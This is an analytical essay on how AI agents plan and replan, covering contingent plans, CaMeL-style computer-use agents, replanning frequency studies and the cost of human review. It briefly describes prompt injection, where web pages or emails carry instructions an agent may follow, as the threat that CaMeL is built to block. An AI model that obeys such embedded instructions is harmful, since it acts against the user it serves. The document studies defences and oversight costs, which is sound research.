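Even where a fixed plan is possible, the theory needs a complete list of what might happen. In Golovin and Krause's model, the planner starts with a finite set of options, a set of states that each option could be in, and the probability of every combination. They acknowledge that a planner may have the probabilities wrong, and say that coping with this raises open problems. A missing possibility is worse than a wrong probability, because it in effect has a probability of zero, which no amount of updating can raise.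 Half of Dunbar and Klahr's planners made this mistake when they left the correct rule for the toy tank off their lists. ADAPT and NONADAPT would both leave that rule out, so the ratio between them can't measure the value of discovering it.

The invoice bug shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the programmer had searched the program's history by running old versions on the night's data. Every version would have produced a total that was too high, because the data contained the shop's file twice. After ten tests, the search would have pointed to version 1 as the first faulty one. By the theory's standards this result is perfect, because it took the fewest possible tests, but the fault was never in the program's history. The programmer needed a reason to look at the logs, and the calculation doesn't include the value of that step.

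For this reason the gap can understate the value of looking at results, but it can also overstate it. An efficient search skips every test whose result the model already implies, and those are the tests that could show the model is wrong. Suppose a fault was present from version 300 to version 449, disappeared by accident, and returned in version 700. A programmer who halves the candidates tests version 500, sees it pass, discards everything before it, and eventually reports version 700. The 999 tests of the fixed plan would have revealed both faulty stretches, and anyone working out which customers received wrong bills would want to know about the earlier one.

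The figures are most useful once someone has good reason to trust the list. If the programmer knows that a recorded change introduced the fault, and that the fault has been there ever since, ten tests are enough and a script can choose them. Establishing those two facts is often the harder part of the work, and it may take several unexpected results.

A change of goal causes a deeper problem, because the theory compares both plans using the same fixed measure of value. In the invoice case, the programmer's job was to correct the nightly totals, and by that measure discovering the wrong invoices is worth nothing. The discovery could count as a result for an adaptive policy to use if the goal was to charge customers correctly and the totals were only a means to it. But someone would have to have written down that broader goal beforehand, along with the ways it might turn out to matter.

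## How much can a plan written in advance anticipate?

A conditional plan covers only the results its author foresaw. How many results an author can foresee is an old question in automated planning, the branch of computer science in which programs work out sequences of actions. A recent system provides a practical test because it operates a computer without showing its planner the screen.

### Plans that never look and plans that do

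A *conformant plan* is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting situation, without checking which one is real. For example, a cook who can't find out whether the guests eat meat can make a vegetable curry. A *contingent plan*, or conditional plan, branches on what the planner observes. The cook asks the guests whether they eat meat, then makes lamb if they do and the curry if they don't.

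Some problems have a contingent solution but no conformant one. Brafman and Shani (2014), in *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, describe an agent that must cross a four-by-four grid from one corner to the opposite corner. One of the two squares next to the goal contains a monster, and the agent doesn't know which. Every route passes through one of those squares, so no fixed route is safe. But the agent can smell a monster from a neighbouring square, so a contingent plan can have it sniff in a few places and then take the safe route.

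Brafman and Shani define a contingent plan as a tree in which each node is an action and each branch is something the agent might observe after taking it. The plan is a solution if every path that could occur ends at the goal. The tree can grow exponentially with the number of facts in the problem, so it is impossible to write out in full for even moderately complex problems. Their program avoids building the tree by assuming that one possible situation is the real one and planning again when an observation contradicts it, which is a form of triggered replanning.

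### How quickly the branches multiply

Suppose a task produces six results in a row, each with three possible outcomes, and every combination requires different later steps. A complete plan then has 3⁶ = 729 end points, and each run reaches only one.

Suppose the planner instead writes three plans, each covering two results, and waits for those results before writing the next plan. Each plan has 3² = 9 end points, so the three have 27 in total. This saves work because the planner never plans onward from end points that were not reached. But the work stops twice for a new plan, and each time the planner has to see where the previous one ended.

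Real plans are often much smaller than 729 branches, because branches can rejoin. If a website shows a cookie banner, a program can dismiss it and then carry on as it would have without one. Six such checks, with three outcomes each, need only 18 short sets of instructions. A plan becomes unmanageable when many of its results keep affecting later steps.

Another way to keep a plan small is to limit the number of branches and put them where they help most. In *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, Meuleau and Smith (2012) give a method for finding the best plan with at most k branch points. With k at zero, this is the best plan that uses no observations, and with k unlimited, it is the best possible policy. Meuleau and Smith worked at NASA, where the daily plans for a Mars rover had to stay simple because scientists and operators needed to understand and change them, there was little time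 to simulate them, and the rover had limited storage and a slow link to Earth.

### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

A computer-use agent works from screenshots, clicking and typing much as a person would. It normally replans stepwise, looking at the screen after each action before choosing the next. But a web page can contain instructions that the user never gave, and the agent may follow them. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, prevent this by never showing the planner the screen.

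The system adapts CaMeL, an earlier design for agents that call software tools. One language model, the planner, reads the user's request and writes a complete branching program before anything else happens. The program then queries a second model about what is on the screen. That model's answers can affect which branch runs, but they cannot add or change steps in any branch.

The planner's instructions tell it to organise the program around three steps:

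- **Observe.** The program asks the second model to describe the screenshot, or collects the text and buttons on the page.
- **Verify.** Another model call compares this description with a prediction that the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie banner is visible". The verdict determines which branch runs.
- **Act.** The program asks where a button or text box is, clicks or types, and checks whether the screen changed. If nothing changed, it can try a different description of the button or move to a fallback.

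The full instruction for one test task is "Browse the natural products database." The planner has no information about what is on the screen, so a plan written by GPT-5 begins by checking whether it shows a website, an empty browser tab or the desktop, and has a branch for each. The plan checks for cookie banners three times and includes four alternative descriptions of the button that dismisses them.

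The browser is already open at a drug information site, and the natural products database the user wants is a few clicks away, under the site's list of drugs by category. Drug categories do not appear in the plan. If the site's search finds nothing relevant, the next step is to search the web for other natural products databases, which the user did not want. Foerster and colleagues present this as a good plan, and say that even people might need several tries to find the right page.

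Plans for screen tasks are far larger than plans for simpler tool tasks, such as sending an email with a ready-made "send email" function. The table gives averages per plan. In the middle column, the planner did not have the observe, verify and act instructions.

| | Simpler tool tasks | Screen tasks, basic instructions | Screen tasks, full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lines of program** | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
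| **Tool calls** | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| **Branches** | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

A branch here is an "if" statement in the program, not an end point, and many branches rejoin. In the largest plans, roughly half the steps are fallbacks that a given run never uses.

Foerster and colleagues say an advantage of such a plan is that a person can inspect it before it runs. But a 213-line program with 40 branches is a lot to check, and Meuleau and Smith wanted to spare the rover's operators that kind of plan.

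### What does "up to 57%" mean?

Foerster and colleagues report that their system keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. They tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, 339 of which have a usable automatic check. They first ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an ordinary agent, once per task and for at most 15 steps, and it solved 109 of the 339.

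The system that plans in advance, with Claude reading the screen, then attempted those 109 tasks. It solved 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) at least once in five attempts. The other system had only one attempt at each task, so comparing its result with the 57% means comparing one attempt with five.

Each attempt uses a new plan, written without knowing how the earlier ones failed. To benefit from five attempts in practice, someone would have to recognise which one had worked, and a failed attempt might already have changed a file or sent a message.

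The 28% is a fairer figure, though it probably understates what the advance plans can do. The ordinary agent scored 100% on these tasks only because the researchers selected the tasks it had solved. It would probably fail some of them on a second run, and the comparison leaves out any task that only the advance plans could have solved. However, the 15-step limit lowered the ordinary agent's score on the full benchmark. It scored 37.7%, including 30 tasks that count as solved automatically, while the same model has a published score of 58.1% with 50 steps.

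Foerster and colleagues also ran all 339 tasks with UI-TARS, a small open model. As an ordinary agent, it solved 60 in one attempt. When UI-TARS only read the screen and the system followed plans written in advance, the system solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three. The choice of tasks is fairer in this comparison, but the plans had an advantage because a much more capable model wrote them.

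The choice of planner seems to matter more than the choice of screen reader. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved, using Claude instead of UI-TARS as the screen reader raised the number solved within five attempts only from 39 to 41. In a smaller test of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 within five attempts, while the two weakest planners solved four each. The weaker planners left out fallbacks for screens they had not expected. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may anticipate more.

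The instructions made an even bigger difference. With basic instructions and no verification step, the system solved 11 of the 60 tasks within three attempts, compared with 35 for the full version. The researchers had developed the observe, verify and act method by studying plans that succeeded on OSWorld, and they added advice about routine events such as cookie banners and failed clicks. The planner could not see the screen, but its instructions drew on what people had learned from earlier attempts on the same benchmark.

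### Replanning without seeing the results

Foerster and colleagues also built a version that calls the planner after every step. It adapts a design called Fides, in which the planner chooses one action at a time but the contents of each result stay hidden from it. The planner therefore could not react to anything, so they let it see yes-or-no values, such as whether a predicted condition held. The table compares the two versions on the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved.

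| | Whole plan written in advance | Planner called after every step |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved on the first attempt** | 25 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| **Solved within five attempts** | 39 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
| **Tokens used, relative to an ordinary agent** | 1.88 times | 29.6 times |

Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token. The token figures come from a separate set of 17 tasks, on which both versions had five attempts. The version that planned in advance cost $5.40, while the other, which sent the planner the whole history again at every step, cost $76.07.

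So calling the planner about as often as an ordinary agent does brought no clear gain in success, probably because both versions depend on much the same information. A plan written in advance can also branch on a yes-or-no answer, and such an answer can only select among possibilities the planner asked about. If the planner asks whether there is a cookie banner, the answer "no" does not reveal that the page requires a password. Replanning helps when the planner sees the result itself, including the parts it did not ask about.

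Even an agent that can check the current state may not do so. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested language models on puzzles with fully stated rules, such as assigning data to servers with limited capacity. In one condition, the model wrote the whole plan at once. In the other, it acted step by step and could check the current state at any time, but a single action that broke the rules ended the attempt.

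The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable puzzles with a plan written in advance, while no agent acting step by step solved more than 40%. Acting step by step should work at least as well, since the agent is free to follow a full plan. But the step-by-step agents changed the state far more often than they checked it, and most of their failures came from actions that the rules did not allow. These results show that agents can fail to make good use of the chance to observe and replan. They don't show how much an agent gains by reacting to a surprise, because the puzzles contain none.

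### When the planner knows the territory

Foerster and colleagues conclude that tasks on a screen are often more predictable than they look and that current benchmarks require less reaction to events than researchers had assumed. They expect plans written in advance to improve as models get better at reasoning.

There is good evidence that a plan written in advance can anticipate much of a task when the planner knows the software well. In *ActionEngine*, Zhong, Faisal and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent explore four websites and map their pages and what a user can do on each. For each new task, a model then used the map to write a complete program in one planning step. The program could fill in details as it ran, for example by reading the name of the latest person to post in a forum and then opening that person's page.

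These programs completed 91.2% of 655 tasks, compared with 82.7% for Claude Code working step by step with the same model. They were also about three times as fast and cost an eighth as much per task. The system can repair a program that fails, but Zhong and colleagues switched this off for the test, so the 91.2% success rate is for plans that were not revised.

Before the test, however, the system had practiced on one task of each type in the benchmark, though not on the test tasks themselves, and corrected the map whenever something went wrong. With the original map, it completed only 73.1% of the tasks, fewer than Claude Code. The system planned each task in advance, but it relied on results from earlier tasks to do so.

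About 22 of the roughly 58 remaining failures involved searches. The planner had to choose its search terms before seeing any results, and could not adjust them if the site used different words.

A planner that cannot see results must be told even what form they will take. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), researchers using the CaMeL design had to add a description of each tool's output to its documentation, because the planner writes the code that reads the output before any output exists. An ordinary agent can look at the output itself. The researchers consider writing these descriptions a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools, which is reasonable when the tools stay the same.

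### When the data determine the actions

Foerster and colleagues concede that their approach cannot handle tasks in which the data specify the actions, because the planner would have to read the data to know what to do, and the system is designed to prevent that.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in which the agent finds out what to do next as it works. The original CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without CaMeL, three of those models completed between 52% and 60% of the tasks, and the fourth completed 10%. Such tasks had been rare in earlier benchmarks. In AgentDojo, which supplied the simpler tool tasks in the plan-size comparison, Li and colleagues found that only 6 of the 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan along the way.

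Despite the zero, a plan written in advance might be able to handle some of these situations. In one, a bank emails a security code before it will approve a payment of more than $500. A planner familiar with banks could include a branch for that, just as the plans for screen tasks include branches for cookie banners. The version with the observe, verify and act instructions might also have handled some of these cases, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

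In other situations, a planner cannot write a branch in advance because it does not know what steps to put in it. For example, a user might say that John has just sent an email about updating their code repository and ask the agent to follow John's instructions. A planner that cannot read the email can write "open John's email", but the next line would have to be "do what it says". Better foresight does not help here, because the steps are only in John's email. The user, or a model that can see the text, has to read it before choosing them.

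## How often should an AI agent revise its plan?

An agent that can see its results still has to decide how often to stop and reconsider its plan. Reconsidering after every step takes a lot of computation, but an agent that never reconsiders may waste every step it takes after an important change.

Long before language models existed, researchers studied this trade-off in a simulated world called Tileworld. A robot earns points by filling holes in a grid with tiles, but holes appear and disappear while it works. *Introducing the Tileworld* explains that experimenters can adjust both the robot and its surroundings to see which way of thinking suits which conditions.

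*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulation in which agents score by reaching holes that appear and disappear. It compared bold agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time re-examining plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when holes came and went quickly, because bold agents often kept heading for holes that had already disappeared.

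An ideal agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan. An agent can't know that without reconsidering, so it needs a quick way to tell when the plan may be out of date.

### The two procedures

Stepwise replanning is a loop with one decision in each pass:

1. Read the request and the record of all actions and results so far.
2. Choose one action, or give the answer and stop if the work is done.
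3. Carry out the action, add its result to the record and go back to step 1.

Triggered replanning starts with a full plan:

1. Read the request and write a plan for the whole task.
2. Carry out the next step and add its result to the record.
3. Check the trigger. If it fires, read the whole record and write a new plan for the rest of the task.
4. Go back to step 2 if any steps remain. Otherwise, give the answer and stop.

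Much of the difference in cost comes from reading. Suppose the instructions and tool descriptions take up L tokens, each result adds h tokens to the record, and the task takes n steps. Under stepwise replanning the model reads the instructions n times, along with a growing pile of results, for a total of

nL + h·n(n − 1)/2

Suppose an agent has 3,000 tokens of instructions and each step produces a 200-token result. If it rereads the instructions and all earlier results before each of ten steps, it reads 39,000 tokens in total. If it instead writes a full plan and revises it once, after the fifth step, it reads about 7,000. The difference shrinks with every extra revision and disappears if the agent revises after every step.

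A fixed plan with no trigger for replanning is a poor baseline for judging how often an agent should replan. In *AEROS*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot make dumplings and set one step, lining up the wrapper, to fail 30% of the time. The robot succeeded in 70 of 100 trials with a fixed plan and in all 100 when it replanned after every step. The 70% mostly reflects the failure rate the researchers chose. A robot that replanned only when the wrapper was out of line would probably have done just as well as one that always replanned.

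### Similar accuracy with less reading

Otani and colleagues suspected that full plans had a reputation for being brittle because earlier studies gave them no way to recover. In their comparison, the agent with a full plan wrote a new one whenever a tool call returned no valid result. They tested it against stepwise replanning on about 2,000 database questions, such as which film under an hour long features the actor Taylor Lautner, and on 1,000 tasks that required searching Wikipedia. Both versions had the same tools and ten worked examples, and the researchers ran everything three times.

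Testing four models on four sets of database questions and one set of Wikipedia tasks gave 20 comparisons of the two procedures. In 17, the procedures came within four percentage points of each other. The table shows one typical result, on a set called KQA Pro, and the three exceptions.

| Questions and model | Accuracy, full plan with trigger | Accuracy, stepwise | Tokens read by the stepwise agent, relative to the other |
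|---|---|---|---|
| **KQA Pro, GPT-5-mini** | 90.1% | 91.2% | 4.6 times |
| **GrailQA, Gemini 3 Flash** | 84.5% | 69.1% | 3.6 times |
| **GraphQ, Gemini 3 Flash** | 74.9% | 57.7% | 3.5 times |
| **Wikipedia tasks, Qwen3** | 51.7% | 61.5% | 1.4 times |

Otani and colleagues put the usual saving at a factor of two to three. Individual figures range from 1.3 to 4.7, with the largest on KQA Pro, which has 27 tools and so has long instructions to reread. The saving in money may be smaller because three of the four models wrote more under full plans, and providers usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. Many also discount text the model has read before, which is most of what a stepwise agent reads.

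Gemini 3 Flash did badly at stepwise replanning partly because it got stuck in loops. On GraphQ, it repeated an identical call in 36% of questions, but it never did so with full plans. In one Wikipedia task, it had to identify which of two film directors was also a writer and producer. Working stepwise, it searched for one director's occupations, got an error and eventually ran the same search again. With a full plan, it responded to errors by rewording its searches and looking into the other director too. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write out the rest of the plan pushes a model to rethink its approach instead of retrying the last step.

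That may be a weakness of one model more than of the procedure. GPT-5-mini also repeated calls in 40% of the Wikipedia tasks when it worked one step at a time, but its accuracy was only about one point lower than with full plans.

Longer chains of lookups lowered accuracy under both procedures, usually by similar amounts. So did less forgiving tools, which made more calls fail. These results don't support the idea that stepwise replanning helps most with long or unreliable tasks.

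### Acting on a guess

The database questions had a known structure, so results mostly filled in missing details. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that lacked facts they needed to make a plan. An agent had to fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connected.

Agents with a *long commitment* guessed the missing connections, planned a route all the way to the coin, and replanned when a move proved impossible. Agents with a *short commitment* planned only as far as the facts they knew allowed, for example into an unexplored room next door. Some long-commitment agents also received statistics about the buildings. For example, room 2 was directly east of room 1 in 86% of them.

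The table gives averages per building for three models that wrote their own routes. Each kind of agent found the coin at least 99% of the time.

| | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| **Short commitment** | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| **Long commitment, no statistics** | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| **Long commitment, with statistics** | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| **Long at first, short after failures, with statistics** | 1.1 | 2.9 |

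Huang and colleagues report that agents making long commitments with statistics needed about 40% fewer calls than agents making short ones. But the short-commitment agents never received the statistics, so this figure combines the effects of committing and of knowing more. Without statistics, agents making long commitments needed only about 13% fewer calls and had nearly three failed attempts per building. An agent might get much of the benefit by using the statistics to choose which door to try first and still looking around after each move. Huang and colleagues left that combination for later work.

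In a second test, agents moved household objects between rooms and could use common sense about where people keep things. One model, DeepSeek-Flash, made fewer calls per task with long commitments than with short ones (3.8 versus 5.7) but had more failed attempts (2.8 versus 1.3).

A failed attempt in these tests is harmless because an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. In a laboratory, the wrong step can use up the only sample. Huang and colleagues recommend short commitments where mistakes are serious or irreversible, and long ones where an agent has reliable information and can easily undo its mistakes, as when browsing a familiar website. These suggestions are sensible, but the study tested neither setting.

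The statistics were also as reliable as possible, because they came from the test buildings themselves. The models used them almost as facts. In exploratory work, prior information is often wrong or missing, so the results when the models had no statistics are probably the better guide.

### Planning too often

An agent can look at every result without writing a new plan each time. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) varied how often agents planned while letting them see the latest result before every action. The agents wrote a plan at every step, at longer intervals such as every second, fourth or eighth step, or never. The model, Llama 3.3 70B, searched a network with hidden paths and played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft.

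In both cases, planning at an intermediate frequency worked better than planning at every step or never planning. In the network, agents that planned at every step doubled back most often, which fits the idea that each new plan is a chance to drop a good route for a slightly different one. The same general pattern appeared with another model and in a text adventure, although the best frequency varied.

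Paglieri and colleagues express the decision as a comparison of benefit and cost. An agent should write a new plan when

E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)] > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

V is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows a plan from this point, and E is the average over the new plans it might write. The terms on the right are the downsides of replanning, which are the text the agent has to write, the time it loses, and the harm from changing course too often. That harm grows when the agent replans frequently and its plans are poor. These games pause while the model generates its plan, so the time term is roughly zero, unlike in Tileworld.

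The agent learns when to plan through training and never calculates any of this. The researchers first told the model to plan only when necessary, but it tended to plan either always or never. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to decide. It first imitated 1,024 Crafter games in which the larger model had planned every two to twelve steps. It then practised through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), with a small penalty for the length of its plans.

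The trained model scored 0.387 in Crafter, against 0.379 for the much larger untrained one. The scores are practically equal, and only the smaller model had practised the game, so the clearer gain is that it wrote 85% less text. Without the imitation stage, models that learned to plan by reinforcement learning did worse than models that learned to act without plans. The trained agent could also follow plans written by a person, and with that help it collected diamonds, which it never managed alone.

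A detailed plan goes out of date faster than a general one. Paglieri and colleagues call this process plan drift and use chess as an example. An aim such as controlling the centre can last for many moves, while a specific sequence may be useless as soon as the opponent replies. An agent may therefore need to revise its next few actions often and its overall approach rarely.

### How much of the plan to change

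An agent that decides to replan can repair part of the plan or start again. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents this choice in 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and its opening hours. Each agent wrote its first plan from the home page. If it kept failing to reach a subgoal, it could make one new plan, either continuing from its last success or starting over.

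With GPT-5-nano, the main model in the study, agents completed noticeably more subgoals and more whole tasks after replanning, but the new plans were less like those people had written. The share of human steps with an exact match fell from 61% to 56% for plans in ordinary English, and from 68% to 59% for plans in a formal planning language. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that plans made after exploring a site are easier to carry out, even when they are less like what a person would write.

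That conclusion is plausible, but the study can't fully establish it. Agents that continued an old plan had to list only the remaining steps, so some steps from the human plans would drop out simply because the agent had already done them. No agent got a second attempt with its old plan, so part of the improvement may come from trying again. Poor planning was also not the main obstacle. Even with plans written by people, GPT-5-nano succeeded in only 36% of tasks, often because it couldn't find or operate the right part of a page.

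*Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to keep revisions as small as possible. A supervisor model divides the task into subtasks and records which ones depend on which. A planner then handles one subtask at a time and receives only the results that subtask needs. If something goes wrong, it revises only the plan for that subtask.

One example is a five-day trip from Colorado Springs to two cities in Illinois on a budget of $1,900. The agent chooses the cities first, then looks for flights and hotels as separate subtasks. When it finds no flight home from Peoria on the right day, it considers other transport without reopening the hotel search.

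This let the system write 82% less text on Wikipedia questions than Plan-and-Act, a method that revises one overall plan, and 70% to 75% less in a simulated science laboratory. It also scored better than Plan-and-Act in both. Compared with a stepwise agent, its laboratory results were mixed. It scored 56 to the stepwise agent's 58 with one model, and 53 to 51 with the other.

But small repairs can miss problems that involve several subtasks. A long taxi ride home might use up money meant for the hotel, and the best fix for the missing flight might be to choose a different city. The travel tests can't show how well the system handles such problems, because no method met all the requirements in more than 2.5% of the 120 requests.

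Li and colleagues partly address the problem with a wider review after each batch of subtasks, whether or not a step has failed. The supervisor checks whether the results contradict any assumption in the rest of the plan, and it can rewrite, add or remove subtasks.

### When every step succeeds

All the tests above set the goal in advance. The coin is in a named room, Crafter has a list of 22 achievements, and the researchers already know the answer to each database question. If an agent discovered that a question was based on a mistake, it would probably lose marks for saying so. These studies can show how often an agent needs to replan to reach a given goal, but in exploratory work it may also have to find out whether the goal is the right one. Otani and colleagues say that stepwise replanning may still be better for exploratory or highly uncertain tasks.

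Their trigger would not have helped in the invoice case either, because both tests of the code passed. The agent would have finished its plan without finding out why the totals were wrong. A final check of the totals would have shown that they were still wrong, but only after the whole plan had run.

Huang and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale. In 809 of 3,953 planning rounds, a long-commitment agent made a move that worked but took it to a different room from the one in its plan. The agent carried on because the move had succeeded. In 805 of those rounds, a later move failed and exposed the mistake. Such mistakes may go unnoticed in a billing program, which can keep accepting commands where a building's walls would stop a lost agent.

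A better trigger would compare what happened with what should have happened. In the web study, 34% of GPT-5-nano's valid actions changed nothing on the page, which an error message would not necessarily reveal. Aghzal and colleagues had a model check whether each subgoal had been reached, and when they reviewed 50 of its verdicts, they agreed with 41. Missed failures and false alarms both matter. A check that raises a false alarm on 5% of steps will interrupt a 40-step task twice on average, and each needless revision gives the agent another chance to abandon a good plan.

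The trigger would also have to fire when a result undermines a later step, so the agent needs a record of the plan's assumptions, such as "the program loads each file once". The supervisor's review in Li and colleagues' system does something similar. But a list of assumptions can omit the one that matters, just as a branching plan for using a computer can omit a screen.

An agent could avoid this problem by predicting each result and reconsidering its plan whenever the result differs from the prediction, even if it can't identify which assumption failed. This should work well when unexpected results are rare. In the laboratories that Dunbar studied, though, the agent would stop to reconsider after about every second result, which is close to stepwise replanning.

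Early results can reveal a better plan even when the current one would still work. A first search may answer the whole question, or the agent may find a quicker way to locate a bug while reading a log file. The agent can only see that it should change its plan by comparing it with the alternatives, which is most of the work of replanning. It therefore makes more sense to schedule an occasional review, for instance after each subtask, than to look for a trigger that catches every opportunity to improve the plan. This has some support from Paglieri and colleagues' games, where agents did better with intermediate planning frequencies.

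A change of goal is harder still to account for, because Paglieri and colleagues' formula, like the adaptivity gap, judges both plans by one fixed measure of reward. An agent that knew what the billing totals were for might see that the old invoices mattered, though it could still ignore them, as agents sometimes do with evidence they have. If its instructions covered only tonight's totals, an agent that replanned after every step would have little more reason to check those invoices than one that never replanned.

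## Can a person who chooses every next step keep up with an agent?

An AI agent can reconsider its plan in seconds, while a person has to notice that a result has arrived, read it, remember what the task was for and write the next instruction. How much this delay matters depends on how long each step takes and how often a result changes the plan. If steps take a minute and every result needs a ten-minute review, the person makes the work about ten times slower, but the same review barely slows work whose steps take a day.

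### How often should someone review the work?

A simple model shows how these quantities interact. Its numbers are illustrations, not measurements.

Suppose an agent carries out a plan in one-minute steps. Each step has a probability p of producing a result that invalidates the rest of the plan, for example by showing that the bug is in a different program. The agent doesn't notice and keeps going, wasting w minutes on every further step. A review always catches the problem, but it takes c minutes, during which the agent waits.

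If a review comes after every k steps, it adds c/k minutes to each step. The chance that the plan fails between two reviews is about pk, as long as pk is small, and a failed plan then runs for about k/2 steps on average before anyone notices. That wastes about pwk²/2 minutes between reviews, or pwk/2 per step:

overhead per step ≈ c/k + pwk/2

Rarer reviews reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

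k = √(2c/(pw)), with an overhead of √(2cpw)

Let p be 0.01 and w be one minute. An AI model that takes 0.1 minutes to review the work should do so about every 4.5 steps, and the overhead is 4.5%. A person who needs ten minutes should review about every 45 steps, and the overhead is 45%. Each human review takes a hundred times as long, but the overhead is only ten times as high because the person reviews less often. The work takes about 1.4 times as long with the person as with the AI model.

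The formula stops working when surprises are common, because pk is no longer small. The table instead shows the total time per step completed under a plan that was still valid, including time spent on reviews and wasted steps. Each figure uses the best review interval for that case.

| How often a result invalidates the plan | Best interval for a person | Minutes per useful step, person | Minutes per useful step, machine |
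|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | 42 steps | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| **1 in 10** | 11 steps | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| **1 in 2** | 3 steps | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| **Nobody can choose the next step without reading the last result** | 1 step | 11 | 1.1 |

The bottom row is the strictest form of human re-decomposition. In the row above it, the person does better by letting the agent run three steps at a time, even though about two-fifths of the steps are wasted. Roughly half of all results surprised the scientists in Dunbar's laboratories, but many of those surprises led only to a check of the method, so fewer than half of the results made the plan fail.

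The model assumes that both reviews catch the same problems, which favors the machine. In the invoice case, a six-second check might confirm that tonight's totals were correct but miss the question of the old invoices.

Still, some developers already use machine reviews. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes one agent checking another's code and sending it back until it finds no more problems, so a person sees only work that has passed the obvious tests. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a single automatic audit on small models that had to produce 15 files from a patient's records. The audit raised one model's completion rate from 44% to 78% and never used more than 1% of the tokens. But the auditor was larger than the models it checked, and it mainly checked whether files that someone had already requested were there.

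### How long does a review take?

A ten-minute review is roughly long enough to read everything the agent writes in response to a prompt, though most people presumably skim. Claude writes an average of 2,400 words per prompt, according to Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an average adult reading speed of 238 words a minute.

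*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 43 developers used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in about 4,300 sessions. The developers took a median of 1.4 minutes to send their next message, but one time in ten they took more than 20 minutes. The agents completed a request in a median of 38 seconds and a mean of 4.3 minutes. A single model call typically took about six seconds, so a quick machine review could realistically take 0.1 minutes, but one that has to open files and run tests would take longer.

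Waiting for people took up 92% of session time, or 64% if each gap is capped at an hour. The paper calls this "human thinking", but it must include lunch, meetings and other work. By Amdahl's law, eliminating the 64% would make the work at most 2.8 times as fast, and only if the agent could do the same work without further instructions.

Better displays can speed up reviews. Zhao and colleagues asked eight people 14 or 15 questions about each record of an agent's work, such as how the agent had used its time and which files it had produced. People took 145 seconds per question and got 80% right with the agent's standard dashboard, compared with 90 seconds and 93% with a new display. One person's very low score with the dashboard accounts for some of the difference in accuracy. At those speeds, answering every question about one record takes about 35 minutes with the dashboard and 22 with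 the new display. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a larger reduction with a different display, from 99.7 to 44.0 seconds per question.

These savings matter most when someone has to read every result. In that case, cutting a review from ten minutes to five reduces the time per step from 11 minutes to six. When the person can choose the best interval between reviews, the same cut reduces the overhead by only about 29%.

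The participants in these tests also knew what to look for because the researchers supplied the questions, whereas someone reviewing real work has to decide what to ask. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents for research, and the interviewees' estimates of review time were much longer. One whose runs lasted five to 30 minutes needed 30 minutes to an hour to make sense of the results. Four whose runs lasted one to four hours needed between half an hour and three hours. One of those four discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. Some of this time is not really supervision, since researchers would want to understand their results whoever had produced them.

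These estimates suggest that the model should also account for reviews taking longer when there is more to review. If each step adds r minutes of reading, the overhead becomes c/k + r + pwk/2. The best interval stays the same, but changing the interval can't reduce r. A researcher who needs an hour to understand a two-hour run adds at least 50% to the time, unless the agent can do useful work in the meantime.

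### Directing several agents at once

A person can also direct other agents while one agent works. Researchers who study people and robots call the number of machines one person can direct *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from interaction time, which is how long the person needs to deal with one robot, and neglect time, which is how long the robot can then work acceptably without attention.

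fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

If an agent works for 45 minutes between ten-minute reviews, one person can direct (45 + 10)/10 = 5.5 agents. If it works for only one minute between reviews, that number falls to (1 + 10)/10 = 1.1. A person who chooses every one-minute step therefore has almost no time to direct a second agent. Researchers still use this kind of calculation, and *FleetScape* (2026) describes using it to decide how many drones each pilot should control in an experiment.

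*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) measured the effect of autonomy by having people direct simulated robots through mazes. Each person had 18 robots and could use as many as they could manage. An average of 1.5 robots were active at a time when the robots stopped at obstacles, 2.9 when they could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 when they could plan a route around nearby ones. *Plan or not* (2014) found a smaller difference in a simulated search and rescue task. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, was 2.3 for a robot that could plan and 1.7 for one that couldn't.

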